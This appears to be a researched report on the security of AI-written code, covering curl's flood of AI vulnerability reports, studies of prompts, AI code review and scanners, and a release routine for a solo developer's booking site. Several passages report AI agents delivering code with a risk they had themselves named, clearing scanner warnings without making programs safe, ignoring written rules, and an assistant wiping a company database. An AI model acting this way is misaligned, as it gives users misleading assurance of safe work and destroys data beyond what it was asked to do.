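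None of this measures how much work reviewers do. A pull request that waits 13 hours for a decision may take five minutes to read, and one that a maintainer closes without comment may have taken an hour. Maintainers also can't easily tell in advance which pull requests will be quick to review. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that the information available when a pull request arrives only modestly predicts how many comments it will attract or how long it will take to merge.

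Reviewers seem to be looking at more of the agents' work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests that nobody reviewed fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for pull requests by humans. The study averages across public projects so that the largest don't dominate the results. More review should make the software safer, but it also means maintainers are doing more of the work that agents create.

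### Vulnerability reports at curl

AI-written vulnerability reports concern handwritten code as much as AI-written code. They became a serious burden for curl's maintainers when most of the reports were wrong, and the burden grew once most were right.

curl started a bug bounty in 2019, paying people who reported vulnerabilities. By mid-2025, about 20% of the submissions were AI-written nonsense and only 5% identified real vulnerabilities, according to RedMonk. A fake report shown in Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) attributed a vulnerability to a function that did not exist and included made-up crash output. Stenberg required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning people didn't work either, because they could open new accounts, according to the Linux news site LWN. *The end of the curl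 bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the payments would stop on 31 January.

In March, the project went back to receiving reports through HackerOne. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how, by April, false reports had almost disappeared, but the total number of reports was about double the 2025 rate. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had risen to 15% or 16%. With twice as many reports and three times the confirmation rate, the project had roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities to repair.

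Ending the payments may have discouraged people who were only guessing. But maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox and Django, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, so better models are probably the main reason for the change.

For each report, the curl team has to verify the claim, judge how serious it is and write a fix. If the vulnerability is real, they also work out when it entered the code, explain it in an advisory and discuss it with the reporter. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* in May that more than one report a day was arriving and that this work took up almost every day. Stenberg's wife had raised concerns about the working hours for the first time. In the weekly e-mail of 5 June 2026, Stenberg apologized to contributors because the security reports had left too little time to review their pull requests.

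Maintainers can take hours or days to assess a report, while the repair is usually quick. Accurate reports take longer to assess than nonsense because maintainers cannot dismiss them at a glance. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that producing a program to demonstrate the flaw used to be hard for the sender, but now takes "just a prompt or two". In his October talk, he cited an example from the security company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000.

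In October, curl was receiving about ten reports a day. On 26 October, the project began asking people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub and only serious ones privately. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that this lets more people share the work, though it doesn't reduce the work per report. It also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws, which Stenberg considers unfortunate but unavoidable. *Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) recommends that other projects adopt similar policies.

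One batch from November shows what the reports are like now. Anthropic runs a service that scans important open-source projects, and curl had asked to join. The service sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

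The scanner had therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but its label of "vulnerability" was correct in only 11%. The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Curl's maintainers noticed, but an owner who relies on an agent to understand the code might well have accepted the change. The same service sent another 25 findings in early December, all of low severity, and the team postponed work on them until after its next release.

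The reports still make curl safer. Engineers at Aisle, which uses AI to search for flaws, found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person had found. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) describes "nothing but positive experiences" with the company. Aisle's skilled staff work on the findings and have written dozens of commits for curl, doing part of the work that other reporters leave to the maintainers. Most flaws that people now find in curl are minor, but in his weekly e-mail of 14 November 2026, Stenberg mentions a recent high-severity one that Anthropic had reported.

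Curl has a team and a founder who works on it full time. The maintainer of a small but popular package would get fewer reports but would have nobody to help handle them.

### Fewer direct users

Koren and colleagues raise a different concern, that maintainers lose contact with their users. Someone who chooses a package by hand reads its documentation, may report bugs and may notice that its author sells a paid version. When the piano teacher's agent installs the package, the teacher does none of this and may not even know that the package exists.

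Koren and colleagues built an economic model of the consequences. In the model, a developer pays to build a package, finds out how good it is, and releases it only if the rewards from users will cover the cost of documenting and maintaining it. Rewards include income, reputation and job offers. The number of released packages, mₛ, is

mₛ = π ÷ (τ × Λ^σ)

where π is the average reward per user and τ is the cost of releasing and maintaining a package. Λ^σ is a constant that depends on how much packages differ in quality and how easily users switch between them. Halving the reward per user therefore halves the number of packages.

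The share of people who use packages through AI, v, depends on how productive this is compared with direct use, ζ:

v = ζ^θ ÷ (1 + ζ^θ)

A higher θ means that people switch more readily, and the paper uses 3.5 as an illustration. At that value, 31% of people use a package through AI if doing so is 20% less productive than using it directly (ζ = 0.8), and 65% do if it is 20% more productive (ζ = 1.2). If these people bring the developer no reward, the average reward per user falls from 69% to 35% of its original level as ζ rises from 0.8 to 1.2, and the number of packages falls by about half.

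AI also makes packages easier to build. If developers used AI but everyone else still dealt with packages directly, average quality would rise, the number of packages would stay the same and users would be better off. The harm comes from users who stop dealing with packages directly. If maintainers earn rewards only from direct users, the loss of those rewards outweighs the gain in productivity, and both the number and the average quality of packages fall.

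Koren and colleagues' main real-world example is Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages. Its creator reported that traffic to the documentation was about 40% lower than in early 2023, even though the toolkit was more popular than ever, and that revenue had fallen by nearly 80%. This fits the model well, but it is one business, and other factors may have contributed to its fall in revenue. The researchers also cite a study in which access to ChatGPT reduced activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months. This shows that people ask each other fewer questions in public, but not that maintainers earn less.

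The pessimistic result depends heavily on the assumption that only direct users bring rewards. Many maintainers earn money in other ways. Support contracts help pay for work on curl, for example, and most of its users have always relied on it indirectly, through other products. Koren and colleagues consider other forms of payment, but conclude that income per user would have to stay very close to its current level to prevent a large decline in open source.

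The model also assumes that people who use packages never contribute any, whereas AI has helped curl attract a record number of contributors. But these contributors don't fully replace the users Koren and colleagues have in mind. People used to report problems they ran into, while AI tends to find bugs that Stenberg says no user has ever experienced. A maintainer may therefore hear from more people but learn less about what users need.

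Money could relieve some of the pressure on maintainers, whether that pressure comes from too many reports or too few direct users. In the post reprinted by mxdwn Games, Verschelde called more funding for maintainers the only workable solution and asked for donations to Godot. Stenberg wants more of the companies that build curl into their products to buy support contracts so that the project can pay more developers, but he does not expect much to change.

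## Trials of better prompts, security instructions and AI review

Solo developers can ask their assistant to write code more carefully, or have a model search the finished code for flaws. Either could replace part of the review a colleague would do. Researchers have tested both, along with scanners that send their warnings back to the assistant.

### Replaying 70 old flaws

After auditing released applications, Deng and colleagues tested whether a different request, model or harness would have prevented the flaws they had found. They selected 70 flaws for which they could restore the project to its earlier state, reconstruct the original task and clearly judge the result. These cover seven of the eight failure modes, leaving out hallucination because it is difficult to reproduce reliably.

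For each flaw, the researchers gave a coding agent the project as it was before the flaw appeared and asked for the same feature again, without hinting at the security problem. They then checked by hand whether the same flaw or a similar one had returned. The baseline was a short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three models, in a standard harness. Each of the seven other configurations changed one thing. The researchers ran all eight configurations three times per flaw, for a total of 1,680 runs.

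| Configuration | Runs in which the flaw returned (of 210) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Request for code that is ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Added set of security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request to review its own changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
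| Detailed technical request | 96 | 45.7% |

Asking the agent for production-ready code cut the rate by more than half, as did giving it a ready-made set of security instructions. Asking it to review its own changes made little difference. The strongest model did no better than the middle one, and the weakest did clearly worse.

The detailed technical request nearly doubled the rate. Deng and colleagues concluded from the records of the runs that the agent followed such requests more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. They advise people not to supply technical details they don't fully understand. The piano teacher's plain two-sentence request may therefore be safer than an imitation of a professional specification.

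The best configurations helped most in preventing violations of security rules that nobody had stated. These violations returned in 24.2% of baseline runs, 9.1% with the security instructions and 6.1% with the production-ready request. Flaws that came from weakening a protection to get rid of an error fell by a smaller proportion, from 48.1% of baseline runs to 25.9% under either of the two best configurations. The security instructions made no difference to tasks that an agent had put off and forgotten.

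In 90 (20.7%) of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned, the agent named the risk but delivered the flawed code anyway. It often added a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem. Deng and colleagues recommend that harnesses stop an agent from finishing while such a risk is unresolved.

The trial's 1,680 runs contain less information than the same number of independent runs would, because repeated runs of one flaw often have the same outcome. All three runs agreed in 78% of the combinations of flaw and configuration. In the other 22%, an identical request produced the flaw in some runs and not in others. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the 210 runs for each configuration contain about as much information as 95 independent ones, which gives the baseline rate a margin of error of about nine points either way. Comparisons between configurations are more reliable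 than that margin implies, because every configuration was tested on the same 70 flaws. The large differences are therefore probably real, but the reductions of two or three points could easily be chance.

The researchers also checked only for the original flaw, so they would have missed any new one an agent introduced. An agent could also have avoided the flaw by failing to build the feature, and the researchers do not report how often the features worked. They did not test any of the measures together, so it is unknown whether asking for production-ready code helps an agent that already has security instructions. An agent had already made each of these mistakes once, so 25.7% is not the rate for ordinary features.

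### Side effects of security instructions

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) counted every finding that a fixed set of scanners reported in complete applications. The study used 100 specifications, from simple tools to platforms with several kinds of user. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each built two applications from each specification, one from the plain text and one with an added paragraph of security requirements, for a total of 400 applications.

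The paragraph told the agent to follow the OWASP Top 10 and listed specific requirements, such as salted password hashing, checks that users could reach only their own records, and secrets kept outside the code. With the paragraph, the scanners reported 35% fewer findings per application (95% confidence interval 29% to 40%), and the effect was about equal for both tools. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell by nearly half. The agents also took longer, with the median rising from 180 to 350 seconds for Claude Code and from 129 to 168 for Codex.

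However, the applications declared roughly twice as many dependencies. The agents often added login and session packages, even to applications that had no users. This led to more high-severity warnings about known flaws in dependencies, although warnings per package did not rise. A solo developer who uses such a paragraph probably gets safer code but has more packages to keep up to date.

Nobody confirmed that the findings were exploitable. The 35% may also overstate the benefit, because scanners readily detect some of the protections the paragraph requested, such as security headers and cookie settings, but often miss faulty access rules.

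This paragraph was detailed and technical, like the request that did badly in the replay trial. The difference is probably that its details described protections, while the request mostly described how to build the feature. No trial has compared the two directly.

Other trials of security prompts have had mixed results. In a study by Kharma and colleagues, cited by Andročec, prompting five models in four programming languages changed the types of flaw but did not significantly reduce their number. In BaxBench, a general security reminder helped reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but not others. *SecureForge* (2026) tested an automatically improved security prompt, which reduced almost every type of flaw except code injection and missing authentication. The paper suggests that authentication depends on design decisions that extend beyond a single file. If so,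 prompts may be least effective against some of the most serious flaws in small web applications.

Few projects appear to give agents standing security instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 instruction files for coding agents, only 14.8% of which mentioned security. It also examines which written rules Claude Code could enforce through built-in controls such as permissions. Enforcement matters because a model can ignore a written rule, as shown by the agents that identified a risk and still shipped code containing it.

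The code already in a project also affects what an agent writes. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in projects whose existing code was either secure or flawed. When the agents built a new web backend, having flawed applications alongside it reduced the share of correct and secure results by 3.4% on average, compared with having none. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the average gap between secure and flawed surroundings was 35.4%.

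Telling the agents to follow the existing style made them copy flaws more often. Warning them about the existing code, or about security in general, reduced the copying but did not stop it. The backend result, which is closer to the booking application, is fairly mild, but it suggests that fixing a flaw early may prevent later copies.

### AI review of real code changes

A model can also review code after an agent has written it. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SecPRBench, a benchmark of 265 real code changes that contain a vulnerability. Nearly all of the changes introduced the vulnerability, and a few were failed attempts to fix one. They come from nine projects written in C, C++ or Rust, including Firefox, curl and the encryption library OpenSSL.

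The reviewing agent receives the change, its commit message and the rest of the project's code, but no hint about the flaw. It can report any number of findings, but gets credit only if one of them correctly explains the flaw's cause. The table shows each model's recall (the share of the 265 flaws it found), average number of findings per change and estimated cost per change.

| Model | Recall | Findings per change | Cost per change |
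|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 3.1 | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 3.1 | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 3.6 | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 2.6 | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 2.2 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 1.7 | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 1.6 | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 2.2 | $3.33 |

These results are impressive because the project's usual checks had let all of these flaws into its code. The differences between the top four models are not statistically significant, but GLM 5.3 cost about 11 times as much per change as Claude Opus 5.5, so price appears to be a poor guide to the quality of a review. Newer models can be much better. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed and missed only four that GPT-5.6 Sol had found.

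In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. For example, one nine-line change to curl left a request pointing to memory that the program frees when the connection closes. All eight models reported a problem in the right file, but four said the program never freed the memory, which is almost the opposite problem, and the three GPT models described a logic error. An experienced programmer who looked at the line might still notice the real flaw, but a solo developer who passes the report back to an agent could get a fix for a problem that doesn't exist.

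Combining models helped up to a point. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 together found 238 of the flaws (89.8%). Using all three would cost about $8.80 per change and produce roughly ten findings to read, some of them duplicates. The other five models found only four more flaws, and all eight missed the remaining 23. If the models' mistakes were independent, all eight would be expected to miss fewer than one flaw. The models may tend to miss the same kinds of flaws, though some of the 23 may be very hard to find or to explain in the way the benchmark requires.

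Two harnesses designed for security review had opposite effects on recall. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered the recall of GPT-5.6 Sol from 55.8% to 47.5%, mainly because it often reported nothing, and cost about five times as much. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised the recall of Claude Opus 5.5 from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it finished. It also raised the median cost about tenfold, to $3.65, and the number of findings per change from 2.5 to 8.4. Part of the difference between the harnesses may be how readily each reports a doubtful finding. Their instructions and budgets also differed, so the comparison does not show which feature made the difference.

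A reviewer that reports fewer problems could still be better if it raises fewer false alarms, but Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms. Every change in the main test contained a real flaw, and nobody checked whether the agents' other findings were right. When the agents reviewed versions with the flaw repaired, the top four still reported something in 83% to 97% of cases. Some of those findings may be other real flaws, but repairing code until the reviewer reports nothing could take a solo developer a very long time.

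Claude Opus 5.5 scored all the reports, including its own, although a second model agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts on reports that contained findings.

### Results for web applications

The results for Firefox and OpenSSL may not apply to a booking page. About 64% of the flaws in SecPRBench were memory errors or integer overflows, in which a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it. Such flaws are common in C but rare in ordinary JavaScript or Python. The models found 73.1% of memory errors on average but only 51.5% of logic errors, the category most similar to a missing permission check. They also did worse when a flaw's cause was spread over several files, as access rules often are.

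On the other hand, an agent can read all of a small application but not all of Firefox. The mistakes in such an application may also be simpler than those that got past Firefox's own reviewers. Recall for small web applications could therefore be higher or lower than in SecPRBench.

*ABSENTIA* (2026) tests an AI review method on 30 published access-control flaws from 25 projects that span three languages and nine web frameworks. The method's AI agents list the requests that an application accepts, work out from its code what each should guarantee, and look for ways to violate that guarantee. They found 19 of the 30 flaws. The static analysis programs CodeQL and Semgrep found none, because they mostly follow data through a program, and a missing permission check creates no suspicious data flow.

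About half of the agents' reports (51%) were correct. A maintainer with hundreds of reports would find checking them tiring, but the piano teacher could check many of them with a second account. The projects in this test had published security advisories, so they may be better maintained than most vibe-coded applications.

*SecProbe* (2026) tested whether agents could both find and repair vulnerabilities. The best set-up succeeded in 28.33% of tasks, but this is not a general success rate because the benchmark selects tasks according to how well the agent is doing.

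### Scanners and automatic repair

Static analysis programs are cheap and run in seconds, and a harness can pass their warnings straight to the agent. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran a scanner after every line a model wrote. If the scanner raised a warning, the harness deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the warning to the model's instructions and let the model continue from there.

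The scanner method helped only the most capable of the three models tested, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. On a benchmark selected for flaws that scanners can detect, the share of its programs that both worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. The model reached 63.5% without a scanner by repeatedly criticising and rewriting its own code, but this used 18.3 times as much output text as writing the code once, compared with 1.7 times for the scanner method.

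On a second benchmark, the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so the models had almost no warnings to act on. On BaxBench, following a warning often broke the application. The specification required each application to accept outside connections so that the tests could reach it. The scanner flagged this setting as risky, and the models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, even though their instructions gave the task priority over the scanner's advice. Fewer attacks succeeded afterwards, largely because more applications were unreachable.

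Lunghi and colleagues also show that a clean scan is a poor measure of success, because models can evidently clear a scanner's warnings without making the program safe. On the benchmark that suited scanners best, scanner feedback significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, but an independent security check confirmed a significant improvement in only two.

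*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested automatic repair on short Python programs that four Claude models wrote from 26 prompts. A model reviewed each program, the model that had written it made repairs, and two scanners checked the result. The average number of scanner findings fell by 42%, or by 57% when the repairing model also received the scanners' first reports. But the same scanners supplied those reports and measured the improvement, and Surikov did not test whether the repaired programs still worked.

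Depending on the model and method, 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a type of finding that the first version did not have, so the code needs another scan after each repair. Opus 4.8 produced the cleanest first drafts, but Sonnet 4.6's code had the fewest findings left after the more thorough repair method.

False alarms are the other main weakness of scanners, and a model can help sort them. *QASecClaw* (2026) reports that an AI filter reduced false alarms from 560 to 64 and lost only 3.1% of recall. Very small models seem unsuited to reviewing code on their own. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested three open models on a local server and found very low accuracy and many false alarms. The models often reported a hard-coded secret when a program loaded its settings from a separate file, which is a common way to keep secrets out of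 the code. Developers who keep a private project off other companies' servers may therefore get a much worse review.

Some mistakes are in how a program is packaged rather than in its code. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source in an npm package, because the packaging settings did not exclude a file intended for debugging. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) describes a program that checks a package before release for such files, exposed secrets and loosely specified dependencies. The program blocked all seven flawed test projects and passed the clean one. But Xie designed both the program and the eight projects, so its performance on real software is unknown.

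### Whether a model can be its own second reviewer

A human reviewer has different habits from the code's author and has not been defending the design. A model reviewing its own code has the same training in every conversation, but starting a new one removes the earlier discussion, which appears to matter. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge their own code more leniently in the conversation where they wrote it than in a new one.

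Other evidence suggests that models do not favour code because it is their own. *Style, Not Self* (2026) attributes most of the apparent preference to style, such as models favouring code with written explanations. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) looked at corrections that a program could verify and found little sign that models resisted changes to their own drafts. It also notes that surveys of earlier research found no consensus that models can reliably fix their own mistakes without an outside signal, such as a failed test.

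Sun and colleagues asked agents to review code for bugs after the agents had introduced a vulnerability into it. On average, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. This is much more encouraging than the result of the self-check in the replay trial, which barely reduced the number of flaws. However, that self-check was part of the original request, while this review was a separate request about finished code, and the two studies covered different kinds of flaws. The 69.9% figure covers only code known to be flawed, so it does not show how often the agents would have criticised safe code.

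Adding a review by a different model may catch more errors than having the model that wrote the work review it twice. Song (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 items written by a Claude model, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the same model in new conversations found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Two thirds of the material was not code, and Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews.

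Review by another model can also do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and then review the solutions. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original or a corrected version.

| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
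| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired three wrong ones and broke 13 correct ones. Claude's reviews greatly improved GPT-5.5's solutions, but writing and review together cost $0.44 per problem, while Claude alone cost $0.23 and did slightly better. On these problems, a developer would have done best to have Claude, the stronger model, write the code. The study tested whether the programs gave the right answers, not whether they were secure. A reviewer that can run tests should break fewer correct programs.

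A model in a new conversation can therefore do some of a second reviewer's work, especially if it reports problems instead of rewriting the code unasked. The project is still a solo one, because nobody has to act on the report and the person who requested the code also decides whether to release it. The model also lacks a colleague's knowledge of what the application is for, so it has to guess any access rule that the piano teacher didn't state.

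## A release routine that one person can carry out

The piano teacher can't hire a security team but can do part of its work alone. Most of the steps come from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, and from OWASP and national cyber agencies. Nobody appears to have tested a routine like this as a whole, and the support for its steps is uneven:

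| Step | Skill needed | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Use existing login and payment services | Following a setup guide | Audits of login flaws; expert advice |
| Collect less data | None | Logic |
| Try to open one account's data from another | Using two browsers | Audits of access flaws; expert advice |
| Automate that test | Some help from a programmer | Expert advice |
| Scan for secrets and replace leaked ones | Changing keys and settings | Vendors' data on leaks |
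| Restore a backup | Following the host's guide | Known losses; common sense |
| Look up each new package | Reading a registry page | Expert advice |
| Save a lock file | Asking the agent for one | A simulation |
| Wait before taking new releases | Changing a setting | Reviews of past attacks |
| Protect accounts with passkeys | Changing a setting | Known attacks; expert advice |
| Publish a contact, update regularly, announce the end | Regular time | Expert advice |

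### Deciding what not to build

An existing booking service may do everything the teacher wants. If not, the custom site should at least leave login and payments to established companies.

About half of the applications that Deng and colleagues audited had an authentication flaw. A login service stores passwords, sends reset e-mails and limits repeated login attempts, a protection that agents often omit. In its model instructions for code assistants, OpenSSF (2025) likewise recommends handling passwords with industry-standard libraries, though it says its recommendations are based on expert opinion and the literature. A login service does not control which invoices a parent may open, so the site still needs its own sound access rules.

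Using a payment company's checkout page keeps card numbers off the site. The site still has to confirm each payment with the company, because a browser can send a false confirmation. On one Lovable site, Palmer was able to add a record marked as paid without paying. A teacher with a few dozen pupils could avoid this problem by printing bank details on the invoice.

The site can't leak data it never collects. If lessons take place at the teacher's home, the site doesn't need the families' addresses, and it never needs a child's date of birth. A parent's name and e-mail address, the child's first name and the lesson times are probably enough, and the teacher can delete them when a family leaves. Even this short list is sensitive because it shows where a particular child will be at a given time.

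The teacher can write the request in plain language and include a sentence asking for production-ready code. Adding such a sentence more than halved the return of old flaws in the replay trial. Agents sometimes mention a risk and deliver the flawed code anyway, so the teacher should read any warning and ask for a repair before accepting the change.

### Testing access with two accounts

Broken access control affected 64% of the audited applications, and anyone who can use a browser can test for the simplest form of it. The teacher creates two test families, gives each a lesson and an invoice, and logs in as one family in each of two browsers. Then the teacher copies the address of the first family's invoice into the second browser. The site should refuse to show the invoice. The same test works for the calendar and the contact details, and the teacher should repeat it without logging in.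 If the site has an account for an assistant, that account needs its own test.

OpenSSF's *Concise Guide for Developing More Secure Software* (2023) recommends automating "negative tests," which check for things that should not happen. It also points developers to OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, a free list of requirements that a tester can check one by one. The full standard is too technical for most beginners, but an agent can explain the parts on login and access control.

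Testing by hand covers only what users can do through the site's pages. Moltbook's database responded to requests sent to it directly, which nobody would have noticed by clicking around. The teacher can ask the agent for automatic tests that try to read and change data by contacting the server and database directly, as the first family, as the second family and as a visitor without an account.

Such tests can pass for the wrong reason, as they did for the broken login that Waseem and colleagues found. One way to check them is to make a copy of the site with invented data, switch off an access rule there and run the tests again. If they still pass, they aren't testing that rule. An hour with a programmer would help most at this step, because a beginner may not know which rules exist. The tests should run after every later change.

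### Secrets and backups

The booking site needs a key to send reminders, and a stranger who finds the key could send e-mail in the teacher's name. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* reports data from GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanners. In 2025, 3.2% of public commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The agent may not be the cause of the difference, because its users may be less experienced or starting more new projects.

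GitHub has a free secret scanner for public projects. For new public projects on personal accounts, it automatically blocks uploads that contain known secrets (GitHub, *Secret scanning and push protection are enabled by default*, 2024). Alerts can also cover a project's full history (GitHub, *Secret scanning alerts are now available (and free) for all public repositories*, 2023). The upload block recognises only certain types of token and can miss secrets in large uploads, according to *GitHub push protection* (2024) by GitGuardian, a competitor.

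Private projects need a paid GitHub product for the same scans, as Cankurt notes in *GitHub Secret Scanning*. The developer can still keep the booking site's code private and scan it with a free tool such as Gitleaks, which runs on their own computer.

None of these scans covers the code that the live site sends to browsers. The teacher can ask the agent to list every key in that code and what each one allows. Some keys are meant to be public, such as the one that a Supabase site sends to every visitor.

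If a secret such as an API key leaks, the owner has to cancel it at the service that issued it, create a new one and store that in protected settings on the server. Deleting the secret from the code is not enough, because it remains in the project's history and strangers may already have copied it. Many people never cancel leaked secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that over 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Cancelling a key prevents further use but can't undo what somebody has already done with it.

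Backups protect against data loss. Lawfare mentions an AI coding assistant that wiped a company's database. A backup that nobody has tried to restore may be incomplete or unreadable, so the teacher should restore one into a separate copy of the site and check that the families, lessons and invoices are all there. The copy's e-mail needs to be switched off first, or parents may get every reminder twice.

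At least one backup should be stored where the agent has no permission to delete it. Backups contain the same private data as the live site, so they need the same protection. Anything that parents enter after the latest backup can't be restored from it, so a site that is backed up daily can lose up to a day of bookings.

### Choosing and updating packages

Looking up a package in the registry before the agent installs it can reveal that the name is invented or misspelled. OpenSSF's *Concise Guide for Evaluating Open Source Software* (2025) starts with whether the project needs the package at all. If it does, the developer should follow the link from the package's official website, see who publishes it and when it first appeared, and check whether a similar name is much more popular. The guide also recommends checking for a release within the past 12 months and more than one maintainer, which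 most solo developers' own packages lack. The free site deps.dev shows a package's known vulnerabilities and an automated security score.

These checks take a few minutes per package and require no programming, but age and popularity are only clues to whether a package is safe. *CHASE* (2026) describes a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. The teacher also can't look up the hundreds of indirect dependencies that a web application may have.

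The next step is to control which package versions the site installs. A JavaScript project usually accepts a range of versions for each package. The entry "^1.2.0", for example, allows any version from 1.2.0 up to but not including 2.0.0, so a fresh installation may fetch a release that is only minutes old. Developers often specify an exact version instead, a practice called pinning. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, simulated a year of npm installations and found that pinning only the packages a project names does little against malicious updates, because those packages still accept new versions of their own dependencies.

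In projects with at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies, pinning increased the exposure. Where it can, npm shares one copy of a package among all the packages that need it. Exact version numbers conflict more often, so npm installs extra copies, which can bring in further dependencies that accept new releases.

The better method is a lock file, which records the exact version of every package, direct and indirect. The teacher can ask the agent to save one with the project and install from it. Only 44% of the GitHub projects in the study had done so. A lock file works for an application such as the booking site, but a developer who publishes an npm package can't pass its lock file to the people who install it.

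Locked versions keep their flaws until somebody updates them. According to *Original Sin of npm* (2026), 232,836 of 1,077,946 npm packages (22%) depended on at least one vulnerable package, and many still used old versions long after a fix was available. The teacher has to update, but preferably not on the day a new version comes out. In September 2025, an attacker tricked one npm maintainer into giving up login details and published malicious versions of packages with more than 2 billion combined weekly downloads. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that the registry removed them after about two hours.

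A waiting period, or cooldown, would have kept those versions out. Since July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited three days after a release before proposing the update, but it proposes security updates immediately (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). GitHub bases the three days on a review of 21 widely reported attacks, most of which a cooldown could have filtered out. Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a smaller review by William Woodruff, in which eight of ten attacks had a window of opportunity of less than a week.

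Both reviews probably overstate how well waiting works, because they can't include attacks that nobody has discovered. A blogger writing as insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, doubts that waiting really solves the problem of malicious packages. It depends on someone else finding the problem, and GitHub says that it does little against backdoors that stay dormant. Still, it is an easy defence against a common type of attack. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had used Dependabot's cooldown feature before it became the default, most often with a delay of seven days. They did not measure whether it prevented attacks.

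Dependabot's default applies only to projects with a Dependabot settings file, which 83% of the popular projects that Tanaka and colleagues checked did not have. It also covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes, so an agent that runs an install command can still fetch a brand-new release. Willison lists several package managers that now have their own setting to block brand-new releases, including npm since version 11.10.0 and pip, Python's standard installer, since version 26.0.

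Regular updates also help with GitHub's slow security alerts. A fix can arrive as an ordinary update after three days, even if its advisory is still waiting for review and the alert takes weeks.

### Publishing and looking after the site

Someone who takes over the teacher's hosting account can bypass every access rule on the site. The first of three levels in OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026), which applies to projects of any size, requires multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides the password. It also accepts passkeys. A passkey works only on the genuine website, so a convincing copy can't capture it as it could a typed password and one-time code. The teacher should protect the e-mail account first, because it can reset the others, and then the accounts for the code, the hosting, the database and the domain name.

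This doesn't protect a computer that is already infected. In September 2026, Willison shared a warning from the team that runs the package registry for the Rust programming language. It said that attackers had invited package owners to video calls and got them to install a supposedly missing audio component.

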